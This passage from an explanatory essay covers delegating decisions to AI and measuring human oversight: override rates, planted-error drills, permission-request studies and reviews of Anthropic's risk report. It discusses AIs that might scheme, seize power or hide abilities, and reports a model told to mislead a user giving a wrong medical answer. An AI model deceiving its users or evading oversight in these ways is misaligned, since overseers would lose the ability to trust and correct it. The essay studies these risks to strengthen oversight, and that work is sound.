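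They begin with an AI that shares her values, and ask when she should be willing to let it make any decision at all. The answer is when she has *total trust* in it. This means that, for any quantity X and any number t, learning that the AI's estimate of X is t or higher would bring her own estimate to t or higher too:

E(X | the AI expects X to be at least t) ≥ t

Here E stands for her own expectation. X could be the profit on a loan, tomorrow's rainfall or the number of deaths in a war.

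If a person believes an AI's estimates are too high on average in even one kind of case, there is a possible decision that she shouldn't delegate to it. Suppose a bank believes that when its AI expects a loan to earn at least $500, such loans earn $300 on average. Another lender offers to sell the bank loans for a fee of $500 each. The AI will buy whenever it expects a loan to earn at least $500, so the bank should expect to lose an average of $200 per loan. It would do better to refuse every offer than to let the AI decide.

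Anyone can construct a decision like this from any gap between what the AI expects and what the person would expect after learning the AI's expectation. Someone willing to delegate every decision can therefore have no such gaps on any subject. Herrmann and colleagues cite earlier work proving the converse, that someone who totally trusts an AI that shares her values never expects to do worse by letting it choose.

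Hardly anyone trusts an adviser this much, but a person can sensibly delegate one kind of decision with much less trust. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a bet that, put in dollars, pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. The person doesn't yet know what the bet will cost. She thinks the chance of rain is 50%. She knows the AI will forecast either 60% or 40%, but thinks it is far too cautious, because she is certain that it will rain if the forecast is 60% and stay dry if it is 40%. She has to decide before hearing the forecast whether to delegate.

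| Price of the bet | Her average gain if she chooses | Her average gain if the AI chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| 50 cents | 0 | 25 cents |
| 90 cents | 0 | 0 |

At 50 cents, the AI buys the bet only when it forecasts 60%, so it wins every bet it buys. At any price, including the other two, it does no worse than she would, so she should let it choose even though she sometimes disagrees. For example, if the bet costs 90 cents and the AI forecasts 60%, the AI will refuse, though she would gladly pay 90 cents for a certain dollar.

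Suppose instead that the 90-cent bet applies only on days when the AI forecasts 60%, and nobody pays anything on other days. She would gain five cents on average by accepting it, but the AI would turn it down, so she should decide on this bet herself and delegate ordinary bets on rain.

The conditions for delegating everything are stricter still if the AI's values may differ from hers. Herrmann and colleagues prove that she would have to agree with the AI's preferences between any two actions once she learned what it believed and wanted. Suppose a bank's AI values selling the supplier's insurance as though it earned the bank an extra $10. If one loan comes with that insurance and another is $5 more profitable without it, the AI will choose the less profitable loan. That $5 loss breaks the condition, as would any smaller loss, no matter how rarely the choice comes up, so an AI can fail the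 condition and still be well worth using.

For most purposes, people can compare average results instead, but reach also matters. Suppose the credit officer reviews 20 loans a day that earn the bank $400 each, or $8,000. A system that is a little too generous might earn only $300 a loan but handle 120 a day, earning $36,000. But instant approval might also attract people every other lender has refused. If the average loan then loses $50, the bank loses $6,000 a day. This could happen without any change in the system's values or accuracy, because the applicants have changed.

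The mathematics assumes that the person and the AI both maximise expected value, which Herrmann and colleagues admit is rarely true in practice, especially of AI based on neural networks. A bigger difficulty is that the comparison requires an estimate of how often the AI will act against the person's interests. The bank can get one for ordinary loans from its records, but a company that suspects its AI of scheming can't, for the reasons already given. A small error in any estimate the company made could outweigh every other figure in the calculation.

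### When to hand over the largest decisions

Greenblatt and Stastny have to make that sort of estimate in their Redwood Research essay on deference. They consider an AI company that has little time, perhaps because a reckless rival is close behind. Its AIs would do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with outside dangers and make strategic decisions. They argue that the company should hand this work to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research and strategy.

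They think smarter AIs would be harder to oversee, more likely to scheme and better able to seize power. AIs as smart as top human experts might already work more than 30 times as fast as people, so the company could get a lot done without building smarter ones. Once in charge, those AIs could help decide whether to build and defer to more capable ones.

The first AIs would only have to be good enough to make their successors more aligned, wiser and more competent, with each generation improving the next. Greenblatt and Stastny call this the "Basin of Good Deference". They are fairly confident that something like it exists, but unsure how it works or how hard it would be to reach. They guess that if the handover started well, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over rivals.

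This guess leaves out much of the danger, because they mostly assume that someone has separately made sure the first AIs aren't scheming and that nothing else makes tests of their behaviour misleading. They also say that deferring in a rush would be hugely risky and that buying more time would be far better.

Their recommendation is easiest to assess next to the alternatives. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the last column assumes that the two kinds of disaster are independent.

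| The company's plan | Its own AIs cause a disaster | An outside danger causes one | At least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check all important work | 3% | 40% | 42% |
| Defer to AIs about as able as top experts | 15% | 10% | 24% |
| Build much more capable AIs, then defer | 30% | 5% | 34% |

With these figures, early deference is the least bad plan. But if the outside danger under the first plan were 10% instead of 40%, that plan's total would be about 13%, and the company should keep checking. The case for deferring early therefore depends on both the AIs and the danger from the rest of the world. A company that wants to go faster has a reason to exaggerate the threat from its rivals.

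Greenblatt gave three conditions for a full decision handoff to go well in a comment on Kokotajlo's post:

1. The AIs are wise and competent even on tasks that are extremely hard to check, such as choosing an AI company's safety strategy.
2. They are really trying to do what people want on those tasks.
3. They aren't seeking power for their own ends, or at least not much.

Kokotajlo had mentioned the third condition, but Greenblatt thought the first two might be bigger obstacles in practice. An AI that doesn't seek power could still give bad strategic advice, and people might not find out until they had followed it. Testing for the first condition is also hard because experienced researchers often disagree about which of two safety proposals is better.

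The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a much broader case for handoff in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research group Forethought. The blogger argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Developers can build AIs with moral aims, whereas evolution shaped people without moral aims guiding it, so AIs could become far more honest and compassionate than humans. They could also be much smarter, and fast enough to respond when technology is changing too quickly for people to keep up.

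Bentham's Bulldog wants these AIs to question current human values as well as act on them. One reason is that a mistake about ethics could waste most of the good a future civilisation might achieve. Some philosophers think a population's value is its total welfare. Others think an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some level. The best future by the first standard might contain enormous numbers of lives below that level, and would then be bad by the second. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people will settle such questions, or act on the answer if AIs find it.

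The essay sets demanding conditions for the handoff. There should be strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. The AIs should be good at philosophy, have stable preferences, and be willing to change their values for good reasons. They should also be intelligent enough for the decisions they would make and have done well at less important tasks, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most decisions only to AIs with "immense cognitive superiority".

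The evidence that AIs will be virtuous is thin. Bentham's Bulldog points out that chatbots already give more reasonable answers to important questions than most people do, but developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of. Chatbots might give such answers without having the virtues they suggest. The essay also compares handoff to representative democracy, in which voters give power to politicians. Voters can remove politicians at the next election, even if the politicians are cleverer than they are. People might find it much harder to take power back from AIs that controlled the legal system.

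Kokotajlo expects most of the powerful people in charge of AI to trust it too early, but to wait too long before letting it make decisions. They might let AIs run their own data centres and improve themselves while there was still a serious risk that the AIs would betray them. They might then insist on a "human in the loop" long after human involvement had come to do little but slow things down. For a time, the AIs would be able to take over the world but would not be allowed to solve problems that they could handle better than anyone.

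He isn't confident about this, and his comparison with hiring a chief executive shows why the delay might be sensible. Human approval still affects where society goes if the AIs are honest and obedient but have different values. But requiring approval for each decision may offer little protection against hostile AIs that are already strong enough to take over.

These writers disagree less about timing than they seem to. Greenblatt and Stastny discuss what a company should do in an emergency, Kokotajlo predicts what leaders will do, and Bentham's Bulldog mainly asks whether to hand over at all. All of them would want evidence that the AIs weren't scheming.

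Their deepest disagreement is about which decisions people should keep. Greenblatt and Stastny want people to remain able to correct the AIs, and to decide how to govern the Earth in the long run and what to do with resources in space. Bentham's Bulldog thinks these decisions are among those that most need handing over to AIs, but suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of nearby resources. The disagreement depends on whether there are moral truths that AIs could find and whether people are entitled to choose a worse future for themselves, which better tests of honesty wouldn't settle.

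They also disagree about how capable the AIs should be. Greenblatt and Stastny would hand over early because weaker AIs would be easier to understand and less able to take over, while Bentham's Bulldog would wait for AIs far beyond human ability. They differ partly because they would give the AIs different jobs, and keeping a company safe for a year may not require the wisdom needed to plan a civilisation. But waiting would require much better evidence about the AIs' aims, since by then nobody could stop them.

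Greenblatt and Kokotajlo disagree less, since both accept that a risky handoff of trust may sometimes be the best option left. Kokotajlo still urged Greenblatt not to "normalize" it, because a dangerous choice doesn't become reasonable just by being likely. He seems worried about how companies would use the argument. A company could easily persuade itself that its alternatives were worse when it just didn't want to slow down.

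### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tries to set out in detail why people can rely on the company's models for now. It makes eight main claims about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. One is that the models probably aren't hiding strong abilities. Another is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. Its previous report rated the risk "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

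METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

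Both conclusions can be right, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its aims are. Relying on it is like letting the bank's system make small loans. But this reason for confidence weakens as models become more capable, and confidence would then have to depend more on the evidence about their aims. The claim based on earlier models relies on a track record, so it has the weakness described in the second premise. Anthropic itself acknowledges that capabilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

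The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

METR had much more access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

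The public can't fully check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

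Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while having to rely on opaque judgement. Readers who accept METR's conclusion defer to METR much as the bank defers to its system, though they have better reason to think METR would tell them if it were worried. They can also check whether another evaluator with similar access disagrees, which is Lange's third test.

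## How an organisation can measure it

METR's staff are unlikely to work inside the lending department of the credit officer's bank, so the bank has to find out for itself whether its checking has kept up with its reliance on AI. It needs to know how much depends on the system's output, how much of that output people can evaluate, contest and correct, and whether the people who are responsible for the loans can check them.

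No single number covers all of this. Officers who catch 90% of the errors in the files they read do little good if they read only one file in ten. A bank might also have excellent checkers at head office while its branch staff have to explain the bad loans without ever seeing the checkers' work.

The bank can measure how much it relies on the system from its own records, which should include the number and value of loans on which the system made a recommendation, and how many of those went through without anyone opening the file. It is harder to measure how well people check the system's recommendations, and the most obvious measure is misleading.

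### Override rates

Software can easily record an override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change. The table shows three invented banks where officers override 50 of every 1,000 recommendations, or 5%.

| What the officers do | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones they reject | Right ones they reject | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch every error | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
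| Catch a quarter of the errors | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| Reject one in 20 at random | 200 | 10 | 40 | 230 |

A 5% override rate is therefore what a bank would see if its system was wrong 5% of the time and its officers caught everything. It is also what the bank would see if the system was wrong 20% of the time and they caught a quarter of the errors. A quarter is the most they could be catching in that case, since some of their overrides may be mistakes. In general,

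override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d is the share of wrong ones that reviewers reject, and f is the share of right ones that they reject. The bank sees only the total, which many combinations of e, d and f could produce.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An outside audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS says such close agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers are exercising their own judgement. To settle this, an auditor would also need to know how often VioGén was wrong, and whether officers were right to depart from it in the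 other 5% of cases.

A high override rate isn't necessarily a good sign either. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess themselves, warns that a system needing frequent correction probably shouldn't be in use. It still suggests override frequency as one indicator, alongside the rate at which people detect errors.

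To interpret its override rate, the bank could ask a senior officer to reassess a random sample of files without seeing what the system recommended. The sample has to include recommendations that officers accepted, because the errors they missed are among those. The EDPS gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate and says samples should cover different outcomes, such as approvals and refusals.

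The EDPS points out that sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect and may miss errors affecting people outside the sample. If only 1% of the bank's applicants are refugees, a random sample of 200 files will contain about two from refugees. The bank would have to sample small groups more heavily to learn whether the system treats them badly.

It also helps to know why officers overrode a recommendation. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations to log each override with its reasons. Someone else can check a reason such as "The payslip shows a lower income". "Didn't feel right" is harder to check, but if officers often give that reason for one kind of loan, they may have noticed a problem they can't yet describe.

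Averages can hide differences in how carefully people review each case. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. Suppose the manager spends 30 minutes on each of ten promising candidates and 20 seconds on each of 90 others. The average is 3.3 minutes, but no candidate's review is close to that length. The bank should measure the time officers spend on approvals separately from the time they spend on refusals.

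### What people let agents do

Override rates also leave out actions that people were never asked to approve. Claude Code, for example, can ask permission before running a command, but users can turn off many of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests they saw. But 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped the requests, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. As of June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that allowed practically any command to run without a request.

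The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may have read plans more carefully than commands, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and most commands are routine. Anthropic took the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people were clicking through by reflex. The rate alone can't show that, so the company also ran a test with a known right answer.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users do so more often. The article suggests several causes, including growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. An organisation that sees the same trend in its own logs should ask whether its staff had good evidence for giving the agent more freedom or just got tired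 of approval requests.

Suppliers can also change how much their customers rely on AI by changing default settings. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, an automated check allows or blocks each action, and a person usually gets involved only if the agent asks or keeps getting blocked. A company could therefore hand over thousands of small decisions without ever deciding to do so. Companies should record such changes to default settings alongside their usage figures.

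### Surveys

Asking staff takes little effort, and some information can only come from them. The bank can't learn from its logs that an officer is afraid to overrule the system or that she pastes files into an unapproved chatbot, but it might learn this from an anonymous survey. Questions about particular events work better than questions about attitudes. "Did you sign anything last week that you couldn't have explained to a customer?" is harder to answer with a vague reassurance than "Do you check the system's work?"

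Survey answers are a poor measure of ability, though. One researcher surveyed 299 employees at UK organisations that had formally introduced AI tools, in six sectors including finance, healthcare and education. Four questions, answered on a scale, covered feeling confident after a brief review, deferring to AI output and finding it hard to do tasks independently. People who used AI every day reported these tendencies most strongly on all four questions.

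The four answers tended to rise and fall together. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this, was 0.79, and researchers often treat anything above 0.7 as acceptable. But a high alpha shows only that the answers are consistent with one another, and consistent answers can all be wrong in the same direction.

The survey can't show that AI made respondents dependent, because it recorded what they said about themselves at one time and didn't test whether their ability to work alone had declined. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as a "brief" review, and a brief review may be enough for some tasks.

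Experiments find a fairly weak link between what people say about relying on AI and what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, questionnaire scores accounted for only about 7% of the variation in how often people used the AI's explanations, less than half the figure given earlier for following its advice. People who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less. A fall in a department's reported reliance may therefore mean that staff are checking more, or just that they have recently had trouble with the software.

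### Separating good reliance from bad

In the careful month described earlier, the credit officer followed 179 of 184 right recommendations (97%) and rejected 10 of 16 wrong ones (63%). The bank should report these figures separately, because a combined score can improve while people get no better at catching errors.

That happened in an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Adding explanations to an AI's advice raised people's overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. A manager who saw only the overall score might have bought the explanations expecting them to help reviewers catch mistakes.

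The officer's 97% has another problem. She would have approved most of those applicants anyway, so it says little about how she uses advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by recording a person's own decision first, then showing the AI's advice and recording the final decision. They set aside the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, and calculate two rates from the rest:

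- *Relative AI reliance* is how often someone who was wrong switches to the AI's right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* is how often someone who was right sticks to her answer when the AI is wrong.

This two-step design has become common. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided before seeing the advice. But only ten experiments reported relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance, while 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, so their results are hard to compare.

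The bank needs both rates because either one alone is easy to misread. Suppose officers disagree with the system about 100 applicants, and the system is right about 54 of the 60 who are salaried but only 16 of the 40 who are self-employed. Each decision is to approve or decline, so the officer is right whenever the system is wrong. The table compares three ways of settling the disagreements.

| Who the officer sides with | Right advice followed (of 70) | Wrong advice rejected (of 30) | Right decisions (of 100) |
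|---|---|---|---|
| The system 60% of the time, at random | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| The system every time | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| The system on salaried applicants, herself on the self-employed | 54 | 24 | 78 |

The random officer catches 12 errors and the obedient officer catches none, but the obedient officer makes 16 more correct decisions. A bank that counted only caught errors would wrongly rate the random officer as the better of the two.

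*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to identify what each officer is doing wrong. The method starts with the best result anyone could achieve with the available information. If the type of applicant is the only useful clue, that is 78 correct decisions, which requires siding with the system in 60 of the 100 disagreements. The random officer already sides with it that often, but she loses 24 correct decisions because she can't tell which cases to follow it on. Guo and colleagues call this *discrimination loss*. The obedient officer loses eight because she follows the system too often, which they call *reliance loss*. The bank could help the obedient officer by telling her to use her own judgement on self-employed applicants. The random officer needs to learn that the two groups of applicants differ.

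Guo and colleagues developed this method because the usual definition of appropriate reliance can lead to contradictory conclusions. When people with AI help do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet researchers often find that most of these people's mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they rely on it too much. Separating the two losses removes the contradiction, because people can follow an AI about as often as they should and still follow it in the wrong cases.

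These measures can miss errors that matter to a bank. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the AI made the same mistake, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. Suppose the credit officer had already reached the same wrong decision as the AI in all six of the errors she missed, and kept her own correct decision in the other ten. Her relative self-reliance would be 100%, but six bad decisions would have gone through. The bank should therefore also measure the share of all AI errors that its officers stop.

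Reliance is harder to measure when an output isn't simply right or wrong. For numbers, researchers sometimes use the *weight of advice*, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as how far people shift towards an AI's answer. If the officer would have set a credit limit of $10,000, the system suggests $20,000 and she settles on $15,000, the weight is 50%. That doesn't show whether she was wise to move. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counts following advice as a mistake if it made the person's answer worse or failed to improve it. To apply that idea to AI-written summaries, a bank could have a colleague grade an officer's notes from before and after she read the summary, without telling the colleague which are which.

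### Planting errors

Most of these measures require knowing which recommendations are wrong, and for real loans the bank may not find out for years. The bank can instead run a *planted-error test*, in which it puts known errors into the work and counts how many its reviewers catch.

Airport baggage screening has a precedent in Threat Image Projection, which adds realistic fake threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends it mainly for keeping people alert when real threats are rare, but it also records how well they perform.

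*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes *reliance drills*, in which an organisation secretly makes an AI's output worse and watches whether the user notices. The paper compares them to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees. Staff can write the errors by hand or instruct the model to make them. When Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to mislead its user convincingly, it gave a wrong answer to a question about heart disease that it usually got right.

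The main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft emails to patients. The organisers would first choose a type of mistake to plant, which should be small but medically important, since an obvious one would prove little. They would then assess the risk. The email system could block sending during a drill, and doctors could suspend drills when a message is urgent. About one email in 1,000 would contain a planted mistake. Afterwards, the organisers would check that no harm had resulted, explain the drill to the doctor and, if she had missed the error, start with a simple warning. Training or changes to the work could follow if the problem was widespread.

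Hunter and colleagues say that some work, such as nuclear command and control, is too dangerous for live drills, and that organisations should use a separate training environment instead. They don't yet have evidence that drills reduce overreliance. They sketch a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills, but report no results.

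Anthropic tested its permission requests in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

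This is much better evidence than the 97% approval rate, but the testers worked in an artificial environment where a disaster would not have harmed them, so people might be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check. That check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Any organisation with two layers of checking should also calculate how often the second layer catches errors that the first missed. In this study, the automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped six of them, about 5%. They caught a smaller share of these than of dangerous commands in general. A bank that adds a second AI to screen loans should therefore test its officers on errors that get past that AI, because those are the ones it needs them to find.

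Hunter and colleagues would test for overreliance by planting mistakes that the user would have avoided without AI. A bank that wants to know whether it has made a trust handoff in the checking sense also has to plant mistakes that its officers may be unable to recognise.

### How many errors to plant

Suppose officers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%. Their true catch rate could plausibly be between about 48% and 85% (a standard 95% interval). If they catch 140 of 200, also 70%, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%.

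The small test would reveal a disaster like the one in Anthropic's study, but it can't reliably detect a gradual decline. If officers catch 14 of 20 in one quarter and 10 of 20 in the next, the bank can't rule out chance. If they catch 140 of 200 and then 100 of 200, it can be confident that something has changed.

Planting 200 errors takes work, and officers may start to recognise which errors are planted. At the rate of one in 1,000 from the email example, a department that reviews 24,000 applications a quarter would have only 24 planted errors. The bank could plant more or combine results from several quarters. If officers catch 56 of 80 over a year, the interval is about 59% to 79%, though a yearly figure might not show a sharp drop in the last three months.

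The interval accounts only for chance variation. It also depends on the planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, planting more of them won't remove the bias.

### Working without the AI and undoing mistakes

A planted-error test shows that officers missed an error, but not why they missed it. To find out, the bank could give them similar files with no recommendation and a full 24 minutes for each. An officer who catches 30% of errors in normal work and 80% in these conditions has the skill to find them, so she needs more time or a better reason to look. If she still catches only 30%, more time won't help.

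The EDPS recommends testing people regularly without the system's support. Old loans with known outcomes are good test cases, and repeating the test each quarter would show whether officers are losing their skills. The bank should compare each officer's results with her own earlier ones, because a low score on farm loans doesn't show a loss of skill if she was never good at assessing farms.

An organisation can also switch the system off for a morning to test whether the department could cope without it. Suppose a bank's ten loan officers normally handle 400 applications a day, but can assess only 200 without the system. The backlog would grow by 200 a day, reaching 2,000 after two working weeks. Knowing these figures, the bank can decide which applications should go first. The test may also show that nobody remembers how to price a loan, which the bank might otherwise discover only during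 a real failure. The ICO suggests having a fallback and agreeing in advance how long to use it while developers fix the problem.

The bank can test whether it corrects mistakes in time by creating dummy loans with a serious error, such as an extra zero in the amount. It records when someone notices the error, when the report reaches a person with the authority to stop payment, and when payment stops. Suppose loans pay out 24 hours after approval. An officer spots the error within two hours, but her message waits 25 hours for a manager, who then stops the loans in ten minutes. The bank would have been too late even if the officer had noticed the error immediately, so she needs the authority to stop payments herself.

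The EDPS wants operators to have this power, which it calls "stop-the-line" authority, and to be able to use it without fear of reprisal. A drill can show whether they dare to. The bank could run a similar test for customers by sending in complaints on behalf of invented applicants, including one who, like Maria, has the same name as someone who is bankrupt. It would then time how long each complaint takes to reach someone who can change the decision.

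These tests measure little of the bank's exposure to an AI that might deliberately do harm. To measure that, the bank could ask skilled testers to act as a hostile AI and try to get the most damaging recommendation they can past its reviewers. The result would be a possible loss in money instead of a percentage.

### Who answers and who can check

An organisation chart may show that the right person can correct the AI when in practice she can't. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups to decide how much help each would get. Advisers could officially change the result. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the advisers had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. A low override rate in those offices would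 have reflected the managers' caution as much as the algorithm's quality.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were responsible for reviewing automated demands for the repayment of welfare benefits and had the authority to intervene. Many processed the demands without a proper review because their performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

The bank can look for this by picking 20 recent decisions at random and asking four questions about each:

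- Who would have to explain this decision if it went wrong?
- Did that person see the evidence behind it?
- Did she have enough time to read it?
- Could she have changed the decision without being punished?

If the credit officer would answer for all 20 decisions but had the evidence, time and freedom to change only six, she is responsible for 14 that she couldn't properly check. Someone outside her line of management should ask the last question, since she may not want to tell her manager that she is afraid of him.

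### An illustrative quarterly plan

The table shows these measures for an invented lending department, where ten officers handle 24,000 applications a quarter and spend about 12 minutes on each. The limits in the last column are also invented. A real bank would use the earlier formula to calculate its limits from the number of uncorrected errors it could tolerate.

| What to measure | What the department does each quarter | When it acts |
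|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Counts the loans with a recommendation, their value, and files nobody opened | Volume grows faster than review hours |
| Time | Finds the typical minutes per file, separately for approvals and refusals | Either falls below ten |
| The system's errors | A senior officer reassesses 240 random files without seeing the recommendation | More than 8% of recommendations are wrong |
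| Use of advice | Officers record their own decision first on the same 240 files | They drop more than five right decisions for wrong advice |
| Errors caught | Plants 100 errors, ten per officer | Officers catch fewer than 70 |
| Mistaken overrides | A senior officer rechecks 100 overrides | More than a third were mistakes |
| Skill without AI | Each officer assesses ten old loans with known outcomes | Accuracy over a year falls by ten points |
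| Contesting | Sends in ten test complaints | Any takes more than five working days |
| Correcting | Runs one timed drill with 50 dummy loans | Any would have paid out |
| Worst loss | Testers try to get the most harmful loan approved | The loss is more than the bank can absorb |
| Responsibility | Asks the four questions about 20 decisions | Anyone answers for decisions she couldn't check |

The department should agree on the limits before it sees the results, and name someone who can reduce the workload if a result crosses one. Otherwise its managers will be tempted to explain away each bad figure. It should repeat the main tests whenever the supplier changes the system, without waiting for the next quarter. The EDPS notes that a change in a system's logic can make earlier training obsolete.

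Smaller organisations could start by counting how much depends on the AI, planting 20 errors and asking the four questions. These three checks would take a few days and would expose the worst problems.

### Costs

The plan would take about 370 hours a quarter, assuming that a senior officer takes 24 minutes to recheck each file and that each planted error takes half an hour to invent. That is nearly 8% of ten officers' working time, and at $60 an hour it would cost about $22,000.

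The measurement plan costs $22,000 and prevents no errors by itself, so its value depends on what the bank does with the results. If 8% of the system's recommendations are wrong, the department receives 1,920 wrong ones a quarter. Raising the catch rate by one percentage point would stop about 19 of them. If each would have cost the bank $2,000, stopping 11 would cover the cost of the plan.

For the charity's thank-you letters mentioned earlier, an occasional look at a few of them would be enough.

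### Gaming and unrealistic tests

Any of these measures can become unreliable once people's pay or reputation depends on it. If the bank sets a target of 10% overrides, officers can meet it by rejecting borderline applicants. If it rewards them for catching planted errors, they can catch more by rejecting more overall. The plan guards against this by also counting mistaken overrides.

A manager who wants to keep sending each officer 40 files a day also has a reason to make the tests easy by planting obvious errors. An internal auditor, or someone else who gains nothing from the volume of loans, should therefore choose the errors. Officers may learn to recognise the tests if every planted error is a missing digit, or they may warn one another during a drill. Hunter and colleagues worry that some people would avoid drills by switching to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor.

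Even honest testers tend to plant the errors they can think of. A bank might plant wrong incomes and forged payslips because it has seen them before, while the system's real mistakes involve a type of business that nobody there understands. Its officers would then do well on the test but miss those mistakes in their work. The bank can help correct for this by planting more errors of the kind the senior officer finds in the random sample and comparing how often officers catch them.

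The bank should plant unfair recommendations as well as inaccurate ones. The EDPS cites a European Commission study in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more likely to follow a fair AI's recommendations than a biased one's, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Officers who reliably notice a wrong income might therefore miss it when the system recommends refusing a woman and approving a man with the same finances. The bank could plant such pairs of applications in different officers' queues and compare the decisions.

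An organisation can roughly estimate how many errors its checkers miss by having two people check the same files separately. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second person found 12 of the first person's 30, or 40%. If she finds 40% of all errors, then the total is 20 divided by 0.4, or 50. Together they found 38, so about 12 remain undetected. The true number is probably higher, because both people will tend to miss the errors that are hard for everyone to find.

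Planting errors also makes them more common than they normally are. If the real system makes one mistake in 2,400 recommendations and the bank plants ten for every real one, officers will see about eleven times as many. They may become more alert and catch more, which is good for the bank's customers as long as the planting continues. But their score won't show how well they would do if the bank stopped planting errors.

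### Fairness to staff

Staff may reasonably resent an employer that plants errors to test them. Hunter and colleagues warn that they could become anxious about being tricked at any moment, or so suspicious that they reject good advice. They suggest monitoring morale and explaining each drill afterwards. The bank could also tell its officers that it plants errors, how it uses the results and who sees them, without saying when the next error is coming.

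The bank should be very reluctant to judge individual officers by their results. An officer who catches seven of her ten planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. If all ten officers had a true catch rate of 70%, there would be an 80% chance that at least one of them caught five or fewer in a given quarter, and the bank might retrain or fire that officer for being unlucky.

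Results for the whole department are more reliable and point to things managers control. If catch rates fall late in the day, as the testers' did late in their sessions, the bank can shorten the reviewing shift. If everyone misses errors in farm loans, it can hire someone who understands farms. The EDPS says failures should lead to a review of the whole system instead of a search for scapegoats. The planted-error test should follow the same rule, or officers will have good reason to hide what they don't understand.
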